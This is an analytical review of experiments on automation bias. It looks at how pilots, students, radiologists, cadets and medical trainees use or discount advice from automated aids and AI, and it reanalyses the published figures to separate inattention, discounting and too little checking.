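Researchers can use people's choices and response times in quick decisions to estimate how advice affects their use of other evidence. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each possible response has its own running total of evidence. Each total starts at a random low level and grows at a steady rate, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. The rate depends on how strongly the display supports that response, and the threshold depends on how cautious the person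 is.

In this model, advice can change the rates in two ways. Excitation makes the total grow faster for the response that agrees with the advice, and inhibition makes it grow more slowly for the response that disagrees. As a simplified example, suppose an air traffic controller has to judge whether two aircraft will come too close to each other, and they will. Evidence for "conflict" grows at 2.0 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" at 1.5. If both thresholds are 1 unit, "conflict" wins after 0.50 seconds, because "no conflict" would need 0.67.

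Now suppose that an aid wrongly advises "no conflict":

| Effect of the wrong advice | Time for "conflict" (seconds) | Time for "no conflict" (seconds) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 | Correct |
| Excitation of 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | Correct |
| Inhibition of 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.67 | Correct |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.53 | Wrong |

In the full model, the starting levels and rates vary between decisions, so advice changes how likely an error is but does not determine the outcome.

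Inhibition is the part of the model closest to discounting, because the aircraft on the display have not changed but the evidence they provide counts for less. Strickland and colleagues report that in earlier experiments people relied largely on inhibition when the aid was no more accurate than they were, and began to show excitation when it was more accurate. Under the formula for conflicting sources, a more accurate aid should get more weight. Even an aid less accurate than its user deserves some weight if it is right more often than chance and makes different mistakes from the user. Inhibition alone therefore does not show that people give the aid too much weight.

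Strickland and colleagues also fitted a version of the model to an experiment by Boag and others, in which participants judged simulated air traffic with and without advice. In some blocks, participants also had to watch for aircraft with particular call signs. A Bayes factor measures how many times more strongly the data support an effect than no effect. For inhibition, it was about 547 in the blocks with the extra task and 1.0 in the others, where the data favoured neither possibility. Neither kind of block provided convincing evidence of excitation.

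Participants also had lower thresholds with the aid, so they responded on less evidence. This is closer to insufficient checking than to discounting, and it suggests that both can affect the same decision. However, the model cannot fully separate discounting from inattentive processing, because evidence for the contrary response would also build up more slowly if participants paid less attention to the part of the display that supported it.

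People may also rely more on an aid because their own reading of the evidence is poor. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, automation had more influence on participants classifying shapes when the task was difficult. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and a person's own judgement is right 90% of the time on easy shapes and 70% on hard ones. When the two disagree, the aid is right 31% of the time on easy shapes and 63% on hard ones, so the person should accept its answer only on the hard ones.

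An average weight can also hide large differences between people or occasions. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) proposed an "activation-integration" model, in which people first decide whether to heed the advice, and only those who heed it adjust their answer. If three people in ten adopt the advice completely and the others ignore it, the average weight is 30%, the same as if everyone had given it a weight of 30%. The remedies would differ, because in the first case most people need no correction.

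### Advice that arrives after a first judgement

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Its effect on how people use an aid probably depends on whether the aid's advice or the person's own judgement comes first. If the aid gives a diagnosis before the person has formed an opinion, as in AutoCAMS, the person may adopt that diagnosis and then discount readings that contradict it. If the person makes a judgement first, the same bias favours that judgement and may protect them from wrong advice.

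Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, studied the second order with 81 participants. Each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms and, after each one, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A recorded voice, presented as an AI, then either agreed with the choice or recommended another diagnosis, and the participant answered again. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and hardly changed after contradiction. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

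Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this pattern as confirmation bias, but an unbiased person could produce much of it. Someone whose diagnosis the AI has just supported has no reason to change it, so the contrast between 45.7% and 1.2% mainly shows that people took the AI's advice into account. The difference in confidence is also weaker evidence of bias than it seems. In a simpler case with two possible diagnoses, a person might be 70% sure of their answer and believe the AI to be right 80% of the time. If the AI agrees, they should become 90% sure. If it disagrees, they should switch and be 63% sure of the new answer. Their confidence would rise by 20 points after agreement and fall by only 7 after contradiction, without any bias. A better test would look only at people who kept their answer after a contradiction, since they should have become much less sure of it.

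The experiment could not measure commission errors either, because nobody scored the diagnoses as correct or incorrect. It does show that people without medical training often give up their own diagnosis when an AI offers a different one. This may have been reasonable, since the participants had few ways of judging which diagnosis was right.

Confirmation bias can also work together with wrong advice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and others, in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect that Rosbach and others call "false confirmation". The aid made an existing misreading harder to correct, rather than leading the pathologist to abandon a correct one.

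In a larger study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also asked people to judge before they received advice. They compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and others that testing was still under way.

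Kahn and colleagues report that the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and rejected correct advice in 45.1%. For the cadets, the figures were 3.9% and 44.4%. The researchers conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. If so, giving an aid too little weight would be a bigger problem in this task than giving it too much.

The number of trials casts doubt on that conclusion. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only trials from the five easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The public completed 3,510 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 rounds should have included AI advice of any kind. The analysis contains 1,592. For the cadets, it contains 516, against an expected 524. The analysis can therefore have excluded very few trials in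 which the AI agreed with the participant.

If the count includes trials where the AI agreed with the participant, anyone who was right the first time and kept that answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice. About half of the public's trials should have contained correct advice, so 718 rejections would be roughly 90% of them. A rate that high is hard to believe for people who also followed some of the wrong advice, but it makes sense if most of them had already been right.

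The comparison between the two groups is more secure. In a separate analysis of only the wrong-advice trials, the estimated rate of following the advice was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill does not explain it, as far as five practice rounds can measure skill. The adjustment matters because the cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, who were barely above chance, and people who can hardly tell the aircraft apart have good reason to defer to an AI.

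The cadets also responded more to the description of the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told that it was well tested and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. People who defer with good reason adjust to an adviser's reliability, unlike people who discount contrary evidence, so this result supports the view that the cadets weighed the advice better. It is harder to establish why, because the groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the public took part three years earlier, in 2022.

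### Errors that people notice but do not correct

Someone can notice that an aid is wrong, give the contrary evidence full weight, and still leave the mistake uncorrected because fixing it takes effort. This is a commission error without discounting, since the person does not believe the aid.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the extra effort of correcting an AI's errors in an online experiment with 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure, while the others also had to enter the right one.

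Participants who had to enter the right figure marked fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more wrong figures, as expected if some were avoiding the extra work. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, although the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for other characteristics. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak.

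The experiment did not measure whether participants had noticed the errors they accepted, and the results have at least two other explanations. People who have to supply a replacement may reject a figure only when they are sure it is wrong, which would reduce both correct and mistaken rejections. They also go back to the table to find the replacement, and some will discover there that the AI's figure was right. That would explain the drop in mistaken rejections, but not the rise in accepted errors.

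The kind of error mattered far more than the effort of correcting it. Participants caught 82% of errors in which the figure was garbled and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Many of those who missed this last kind had probably looked at the incorrect numbers without knowing they were wrong, so they had no contrary evidence to discount and no correction to avoid. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, which fits a lack of knowledge better than a lack of effort, though the bonus was only £0.75.

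The experiment also gives some evidence that attitudes affect how people treat an aid's output. About 1,200 of the participants had completed a survey on AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures, and those with less favourable views rejected more correct ones. People with different views may have given the AI's figure different weight when it conflicted with the table, or the sceptics may have examined the table more closely.

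More surprisingly, it made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. In the Berlin experiments, a single early failure made people check more, but those participants found out that the aid had failed. The participants here apparently received no feedback, so they could learn from the early errors only if they spotted them.

Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the figures and others correct them. This would help if participants had been noticing errors but accepting the figures anyway, or if the prospect of extra work had discouraged them from looking for errors. In the second case, the cause would be too little checking.

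## Errors despite looking at the contrary evidence

Some people open every reading that contradicts an automated aid's advice and still follow the advice. Researchers cannot tell from a log of opened readings whether these people failed to register the readings (inattentive processing) or understood them but gave them too little weight (discounting).

General statements about automation bias do not always distinguish between never looking at a sign of an error and looking at it without taking it in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may follow incorrect advice because they overlook signs of an error, which could mean either, or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

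### Inattentional blindness

The usual model for inattentive processing is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. In a well-known 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris, viewers followed one part of the action in a video while a "gorilla" walked through the scene. Mumaw and Billman write in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that almost half of viewers could miss such events.

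Experts miss things in the same way. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on breast imaging, describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule. About 83% of them, which would be 20 radiologists, did not notice it.

These experiments resemble automation bias only loosely. The gorilla had nothing to do with the task, whereas a person who opens a flow rate to check a diagnosis wants to know that number. Mumaw and Billman give a closer example from aviation. Before take-off, pilots look at the flap setting to confirm that the flaps are extended. They expect to find the correct setting and may look at a wrong one without noticing, as happened before the crash of Spanair flight 5022. Similarly, an aid that is nearly always right could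 lead people to expect the readings to agree with it every time it names a fault.

People also stop attending for reasons unrelated to what they expect. A pilot may look at the display while thinking about a holiday or trying to follow a complicated radio message, and an eye tracker would still record a normal fixation. Casner and Schooler found in 2015 that pilots' minds wander while they monitor instruments, though pilots can apparently suppress this when they know that a short, important period is coming.

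### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

In a 2007 study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens combined eye tracking with a test of what pilots did next. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400, whose autopilot can control altitude in several modes. A small indicator shows which mode is active. The aircraft begins its descent automatically at the planned point in the mode labelled VNAV PTH, but not in VNAV ALT. The experimenters put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during the cruise, so it would fly past the descent point unless the pilot changed the mode.

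Four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that the aircraft was in the right mode. Mumaw and Billman report that nine of the other 16 looked at the indicator while it showed the wrong mode but did nothing about it. If the four successful pilots also looked at the indicator, as seems likely, nine of the 13 who looked failed to act.

Manzey and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people can look at an indicator without seeing it. Mumaw and Billman are more cautious, although Mumaw helped run the study. They write that the nine pilots may not have noticed which mode was active, or may have noticed it without knowing how the aircraft would behave in that mode. A pilot who reads "VNAV ALT" correctly but believes the aircraft will still descend doesn't understand the mode. That pilot has not overlooked or discounted the evidence, and paying more attention to the indicator would not help.

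Many of the pilots expressed surprise when the aircraft failed to descend. This counts against discounting, because a pilot who had understood the indicator would have expected the aircraft to stay level. It does not distinguish inattention from ignorance, since either would lead to the same surprise.

Ignorance is a serious possibility even among professionals. Mumaw's conference presentation *What's it doing now?* (2000) described what appears to be the same study before the team had analyzed the data. The pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, and all flew only the 747-400. Mumaw already listed poor scanning and inadequate knowledge of the system as rival explanations, and after the flight the pilots took a test of how they thought the automation worked. Mumaw says pilots tend to learn a limited set of procedures for using the automation, without a framework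 for reasoning about what it will do.

The study also differs from a standard case of automation bias because no aid gave the pilots wrong advice. The indicator was accurate, and the pilots' task was to notice that the automation was in an unsuitable mode. The closest equivalent is an omission error.

### A wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

The two experiments by Manzey and colleagues address the question more directly, because the aid gave wrong advice to people who had learned to interpret the evidence against it. Both used AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system that shows each reading for ten seconds after a click.

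In Experiment 1, 56 engineering students first learned to diagnose faults by hand. On another day they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. One group of 14 diagnosed every fault by hand. The other three groups of 14 had an aid in blocks two to four. One version of the aid only named the fault, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated version carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

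The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly. It then gave a wrong diagnosis for an extra fault at the end of the fourth block, and 18 of the 42 students using it followed that diagnosis. The share who did so was 43% with the version that only named the fault, 50% with the version that also listed actions and 36% with the most automated version, but these differences were not significant. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

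The students without an aid had diagnosed 18 more faults by hand by then, so they were better practised. In the first block, when everyone worked by hand, the three groups that later received an aid diagnosed between 81% and 86% of faults correctly. At that rate, six or seven of the 42 would have misdiagnosed an average fault without help. The aid therefore probably caused many of the 18 errors, though perhaps not all.

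The aid helped with the other faults. Students who had it diagnosed close to 100% of them correctly, compared with about 91% for those without it, and found the work less demanding. Students with the most automated version were the fastest, taking an average of 20.9 seconds to order the right repair, while the other two aided groups took more than 28. In the last block, when everyone worked by hand again, students who had used the less automated versions controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, but those who had used the most automated version did slightly worse.

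According to the click log, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. The other seven had not opened at least one of them, so failing to open the evidence can explain at most seven of the errors.

How much a complete check protected the students depends on how many of the other 24 also checked completely. If all 24 did, 11 of 35 complete checks ended in an error (31%), as did all seven incomplete ones. If only 15 did, the error rates were 42% after a complete check and 44% after an incomplete one, so checking everything made almost no difference. Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in how many of the necessary readings were opened by students who followed the wrong diagnosis and those who rejected it. This suggests that some of the students who rejected it had also skipped necessary readings, since one contradictory reading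 may be enough to reject a diagnosis, while confirming it takes all of them.

### Why the researchers suspected inattention

Manzey and colleagues considered several explanations for errors made after a complete check. They thought misunderstanding of the readings was unlikely because the students were well trained, and confirmation bias unlikely because the readings unequivocally contradicted the aid. Their main evidence against discounting was the time students spent on each reading. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis took much longer than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace, as if they had seen nothing unusual.

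The argument from training is weaker than it looks. All the students in Experiment 1 passed a written test on how to identify and manage the faults, but students in Experiment 2, which Reichenbach and colleagues first reported, had to pass a practical test. In Experiment 1, 11 of 42 aided students (26%) erred after a complete check, compared with only five of 88 (6%) in Experiment 2. Half of those 88 had already seen the aid fail, which may have made them more careful. Even if all five errors came from the other half, the rate in that half would be 11%. Some students in Experiment 1 may therefore have looked carefully at the readings but been unable to work out what they implied. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a possibility.

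Longer viewing may have been a result of noticing the conflict rather than the cause. Over the first 18 faults, the students who later caught the mistake spent no longer on each reading than the others did. They slowed down only when the readings contradicted the aid.

The averages would look the same if people looked longer because they had already noticed the conflict. Suppose a student normally spends four seconds on each of three readings, but this time notices that the last one does not fit and studies it for another six seconds. The total rises from 12 seconds to 18 and the average from four seconds to six, although the student slowed down only after noticing the conflict. To find out whether longer viewing helps people notice conflicts, an experimenter would have to control the viewing time, for instance by randomly making some readings disappear after three seconds and others after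 ten.

The students who made the error kept the same pace, which is more informative because someone who notices a conflict and thinks it over would probably slow down. These students therefore probably did not deliberate, though they could have noticed the odd reading and dismissed it at once. Their pace does not show that they were generally inattentive, since they had not hurried through the earlier readings. Time is also an uncertain measure of attention. Mumaw and Billman cite research suggesting that short fixations may be a sign of expertise, because skilled pilots need less time to take in an instrument.

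### Asking people what they had seen

In Experiment 2, Manzey and colleagues tried to separate inattention from discounting by asking the students who took part. They gave 88 engineering students, in four groups of 22, the most automated version of the aid. Two groups received five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and the other two received 20. In each pair, one group had also seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students expected to work for five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could tell when the session would end.

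As soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered a questionnaire about what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened to check it, and how the crucial readings related to each other. The researchers compared the answers with the click log. They classified an error as discounting if the student had opened all the necessary readings and could report the contradiction, and as inattentive if the student had opened them all but could not report them correctly.

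Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall a crucial relation between two readings, although the log showed that he had opened both. Only one student knew about all the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. He may have discounted the readings or simply clicked the wrong button.

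Four of the five students who erred after a complete check could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened, compared with only four of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis. If these eight recall gaps had fallen at random among the 82 students, a difference this large would occur about once in 5,000 times. The groups are very small, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

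### Whether failed recall shows inattention

A click proves only that a student opened a reading, not that they looked at it. Someone busy with the other AutoCAMS tasks could open the nitrogen flow reading because the instructions required a check, then spend the next ten seconds looking at another part of the screen. The log would record a complete check, although the resulting error would be much closer to one caused by not checking at all.

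Even an eye tracker would not have removed the problem of memory. According to Manzey and colleagues, a normal nitrogen flow was a sign of the fault that the aid had wrongly diagnosed. The three students who remembered a normal flow therefore gave the answer that followed from the diagnosis. (The earlier account by Reichenbach and colleagues mentions only that the low flow pointed to a specific fault, which is compatible with this.) The diagnosis could have influenced them when they looked at the reading, or only when they filled in the questionnaire. All the possibilities in this table lead to the same answer on the questionnaire, but some of them would lead to different answers if the experimenter asked immediately after the click:

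| What the student may have done | Likely answer immediately after the click | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the reading but looked elsewhere | A guess | Too little checking |
| Looked at the reading without registering it | A guess | Inattentive processing |
| Took the low flow for a normal one because the diagnosis implied it | Normal, with some confidence | Biased interpretation |
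| Registered the low flow, sided with the aid and later remembered the flow as normal | Low | Discounting |

Memory could plausibly have changed afterwards, since the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they recalled their decisions. An experimenter who relies on recall will count someone who misremembers as inattentive, even if that person had understood the contrary reading and overruled it. Manzey and colleagues counted a student as having discounted the evidence only if the student remembered it correctly. Therefore, at least one of the five students discounted the evidence, and inattention could explain at most four of the cases.

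Almost all of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could answer questions about the readings moments after deciding, which makes ordinary forgetting a less likely explanation. This is the best evidence for the researchers' conclusion. But these students had more reason than the others to remember the readings. They had just found a contradiction and used it to overrule the aid, and a surprising number is easier to remember than an expected one.

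A fairer comparison would be with students who had made a complete check and accepted a correct diagnosis, since they would have had no surprise to help their memory either. If they too had trouble recalling the readings, poor recall would be normal after an uneventful check and would not explain why some students missed a contradiction. The experiment can't make this comparison because students got the questionnaire only after the wrong diagnosis. The questions would also need careful design, because when the aid is right, a student who remembers nothing can still deduce the readings from the diagnosis.

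Mumaw and Billman describe a method that depends less on memory, in which the experimenter briefly hides the display during the task and asks for the current value of an instrument. In AutoCAMS, this could separate discounting from the other possibilities in the table. However, people who expect such questions may start to read the instruments more carefully, so Mumaw and Billman recommend building the questions into the normal work where possible, for example by having pilots tell each other what they notice.

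### How an earlier failure changed the error rate

Experiment 2 also tested whether people who have seen an aid fail are less likely to follow its next mistake. The errors fell into the four groups as follows:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Manzey and colleagues report that this difference is significant, though with so few errors it is only barely so. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand had no significant effect. If attention faded as an aid kept being right, errors should have been more common after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, errors were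 half as common after 20, although the numbers are too small to show that experience with a reliable aid helped.

The earlier failure might have protected students by making them open more readings, or by making them read the same ones more attentively. The evidence on this is incomplete. Students checked 97.4% of the necessary readings after an early failure and 92.0% without one, but these figures come only from the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses. Those groups made two and three errors, respectively. Most of the difference in error rates came from the other two groups, which made none and six. Manzey and colleagues do not report how much the students in those other two groups checked, or which groups the five students with complete checks belonged to.

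The two groups that took, on average, 92.0% and 97.4% of the required readings differed by only one error. If each fault required three readings and every incomplete check left out exactly one, 24% of the checks were incomplete in the first group and about 8% in the second. That gap alone could have produced a large difference in errors if students who left out a reading usually followed a wrong diagnosis.

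The early failure affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. They rated the aid as much less trustworthy after the failure, but their ratings recovered over the next 15 to 20 correct diagnoses. They kept opening nearly all the necessary readings even as their trust returned, so a questionnaire about trust would have been a poor guide to how thoroughly they checked.

### When nearly everyone checks

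Students in both experiments opened more than 90% of the necessary readings on average, which makes it hard to test whether people err because they check too little. If nearly everyone opens nearly everything, those who err cannot have opened much less than those who do not, even if every missing reading leads to an error. The lack of a significant difference in Experiment 1 is therefore weak evidence against that explanation.

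The share of errors that follow a complete check also rises as more people check completely, even if a complete check protects people equally well. Suppose that people always err after an incomplete check and err one time in five after a complete one. If 30 people out of 100 check completely, 70 errors follow an incomplete check and 6 follow a complete one, so 8% of the errors follow a complete check. If 90 people check completely, 10 errors follow an incomplete check and 18 follow a complete one, so the share is 64%.

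Differences in how often students checked completely may explain part of the disagreement between the Berlin experiments. In the missed-alarm experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students opened 60% of the necessary readings on earlier faults, and only about 20% of their errors followed a complete check. In Experiment 1, students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and 61% of their errors followed a complete check. This higher share does not show that students in Experiment 1 processed the readings worse, because many more of their checks were probably complete.

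People also checked less thoroughly when a diagnosis took more work to verify. In Experiment 1, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when verification took two readings and 93.1% when it took three or four. The most complex faults produced similar readings, so students also had to intervene in the system and see how it responded. For these faults, they completed 91.1% of the steps. The drop was clearest among students with the most automated aid, who usually opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the interventions. The aid gave only one wrong diagnosis, so the experiment could not show whether students followed more wrong advice about complex faults.

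As the session went on, the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while they continued to open the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as an improvement in efficiency, because the students saved effort without losing any information they needed. Calling it complacency would be misleading, although a count of every click would show a decline.

### Radiologists and gaze recordings

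Radiology offers a test outside process control, and radiologists don't have to open the evidence because it is already on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

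When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among those with moderate experience, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The radiologists had opened the images, but they may have failed to examine the part that contradicted the suggestion, examined it without recognising what it showed, or recognised it and deferred to the system. The ratings alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Deferring may have been partly reasonable, since the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions and their own ratings were far from perfect.

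Gaze recordings could rule some of them out. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, uses such recordings to examine whether people return to the original image when an AI's output deserves a closer look. This measures checking better than the final decision does, but it has the same limit as the recordings of the 747 pilots.

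A study also has to include wrong advice. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study from the same year, recorded three radiologists as they read chest X-rays with simulated computer marks. The main analysis covered only marks that correctly showed an abnormality, and the researchers did not evaluate how the radiologists behaved when a mark was false. The study can therefore show how marks affect where radiologists look, but not why they follow a wrong one.

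A stronger experiment would compare the same images with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. The experimenters would record how long each radiologist looked at the decisive part of the image and, immediately after some of the images, ask what was there. If wrong advice made radiologists less likely to report a tumour that they had looked at for just as long, that would be good evidence of a processing failure. If they reported the tumour correctly but still gave the image the aid's rating, they would have registered the evidence, and the remaining question would be whether they had good reason to trust the aid over what they saw.

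## How much each cause contributes in electronic prescribing

The AutoCAMS experiments that compared complete with incomplete checks each produced between 11 and 18 commission errors, too few to measure how much each cause contributes. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues produced several hundred errors, and the software recorded which pages of a drug reference each student opened. It also included scenarios without alerts, so it can show how often students make errors without an aid.

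The 120 participants were medical students in the last two years of their degree, and most rated their own knowledge of medicines as fair. They each worked through nine scenarios in a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three. The students had to leave out any medicine they believed to be a mistake and prescribe the rest. They could open the drug reference from the medication chart, the order screen or an alert.

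In three of the nine scenarios, the alerts were correct, and the system warned the student only about the dangerous medicine. In another three, the alerts were incorrect. The system did not warn the student about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one, so the student could make both an omission error and a commission error. In the remaining three, the alerts were off, and the researchers told the students so and advised them to use the reference. The researchers randomly assigned scenarios to these conditions.

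The students heard beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them. In fact, half of the alerts in the scenarios were false. The researchers debriefed the students only at the end, so until then a student could discover this only by checking.

Two years later, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analyzed the record of opened pages. They left out one scenario in each condition because it involved an interruption while the student was reading drug information. That leaves two scenarios per student in each condition, or 240 in all, with these errors:

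| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 113 (47.1%) | 20 (8.3%) | 185 (77.1%) |
| Left out the safe medicine (commission error) | 19 (7.9%) | 17 (7.1%) | 160 (66.7%) |

Correct alerts prevented most of the omission errors. Incorrect alerts left the students worse off than having no alerts at all.

The figure of 160 commission errors slightly overstates how often students followed the false alert. An alert appeared only after the student had entered the medicine, and in 13 of the 240 scenarios the false alert never appeared. The counts in the two papers imply that all 13 were recorded as commission errors, presumably because the student had never entered the medicine. Without them, students followed the false alert in 147 of the 227 scenarios in which they saw it (64.8%).

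### Which pages the students opened

The effect of the alerts on checking depended on whether the medicine had an alert:

| Medicine | Student opened its page in the reference |
|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, alerts off | 113 of 240 (47.1%) |
| Dangerous medicine, correct alert | 106 of 240 (44.2%) |
| Dangerous medicine, alerts on but none for this medicine | 37 of 240 (15.4%) |
| Safe medicine, false alert | 111 of 227 (48.9%) |

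With the alerts on, students looked up a medicine that had an alert about as often as they looked up the dangerous medicine with the alerts off. When the alerts were on but the system showed none for the dangerous medicine, students looked it up only a third as often. The alerts therefore seem to have steered the students' checking towards the flagged medicines.

The claim in the paper's title is better supported for omission errors, where there is strong evidence that incorrect alerts reduced checking. There is no such evidence for commission errors, because Lyell and colleagues do not report how often students looked up the safe medicine when the alerts were off. The false alert may even have made students more likely to look it up, since it linked directly to the page.

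Two features of the design may have exaggerated the drop from 47.1% to 15.4%. In the scenarios without alerts, the students were specifically advised to use the reference, which may have led some of them to check more. The incorrect scenarios also always combined a missing alert with a false one, so a student who had just dealt with the false alert might have assumed it was the only problem and stopped looking. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of checking on each kind of error because they provoked both in the same scenario. An experiment in which the system displayed nothing might find a smaller drop.

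### Dividing the rise in omission errors

Incorrect alerts raised the omission error rate from 47.1% to 77.1%. Neither paper breaks this rise down by cause, but the counts needed to do so can be calculated from the published percentages.

Let s be the share of scenarios in which the student did not open the page on the dangerous medicine. Let u be the error rate in those scenarios and v the error rate in the scenarios where the student did open it. The overall error rate is then

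su + (1 − s)v.

The values were:

| | No alerts | Incorrect alerts | Change | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, page not opened | 127 of 240 (52.9%) | 203 of 240 (84.6%) | +31.7 points | 68.8% |
| u, errors when not opened | 73 of 127 (57.5%) | 168 of 203 (82.8%) | +25.3 points | 70.1% |
| v, errors when opened | 40 of 113 (35.4%) | 17 of 37 (45.9%) | +10.5 points | 40.7% |

The figures for v, 35% and 46%, are percentages of scenarios, although Lyell and colleagues describe them as percentages of participants. Each student could contribute two scenarios, and the second percentage is based on only 37.

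All three quantities rose, and each contributed to the increase in errors. The rise in the overall error rate equals

(change in s) × (mean u − mean v) + (mean s) × (change in u) + (1 − mean s) × (change in v).

With the values from the table, this gives:

| Source of the rise | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Students opened the page less often | 0.317 × (0.701 − 0.407) | 9.3 |
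| Students who did not open it made more errors | 0.688 × 0.253 | 17.4 |
| Students who opened it made more errors | 0.312 × 0.105 | 3.3 |
| Total | | 30.0 |

Less frequent checking accounts for just under a third of the rise, and errors after opening the page account for about a ninth. More than half comes from a higher error rate among students who did not open the page.

Using means is a convention, and other choices give somewhat different results. Replacing the means with the values from one condition or the other gives a contribution of 7.0 to 11.7 points for less frequent checking, 13.4 to 21.4 for students who did not open the page, and 1.6 to 5.0 for students who opened it. The order of the three contributions stays the same, and it is also the same in the scenarios with three medicines and in those with eight.

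The contribution from students who opened the page is the least certain because it is estimated from only those 37 scenarios. If we treat each scenario as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for the change in v is about −8 to +29 points, so the true change could be zero or nearly three times the estimate.

### Why students who did not check made more errors

With the alerts off, students who never opened the page on the dangerous medicine still avoided the error 42.5% of the time. They must have recognised the danger from their own knowledge and the patient history, or left out the medicine for some other reason. With incorrect alerts, students who did not open the page avoided the error only 17.2% of the time.

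Part of this change may come from who was in the group. Incorrect alerts added 76 scenarios to the 127 in which students did not open the page. If the students in those 76 were the ones who most needed the reference, the group's error rate would rise even if nobody in the original 127 behaved differently.

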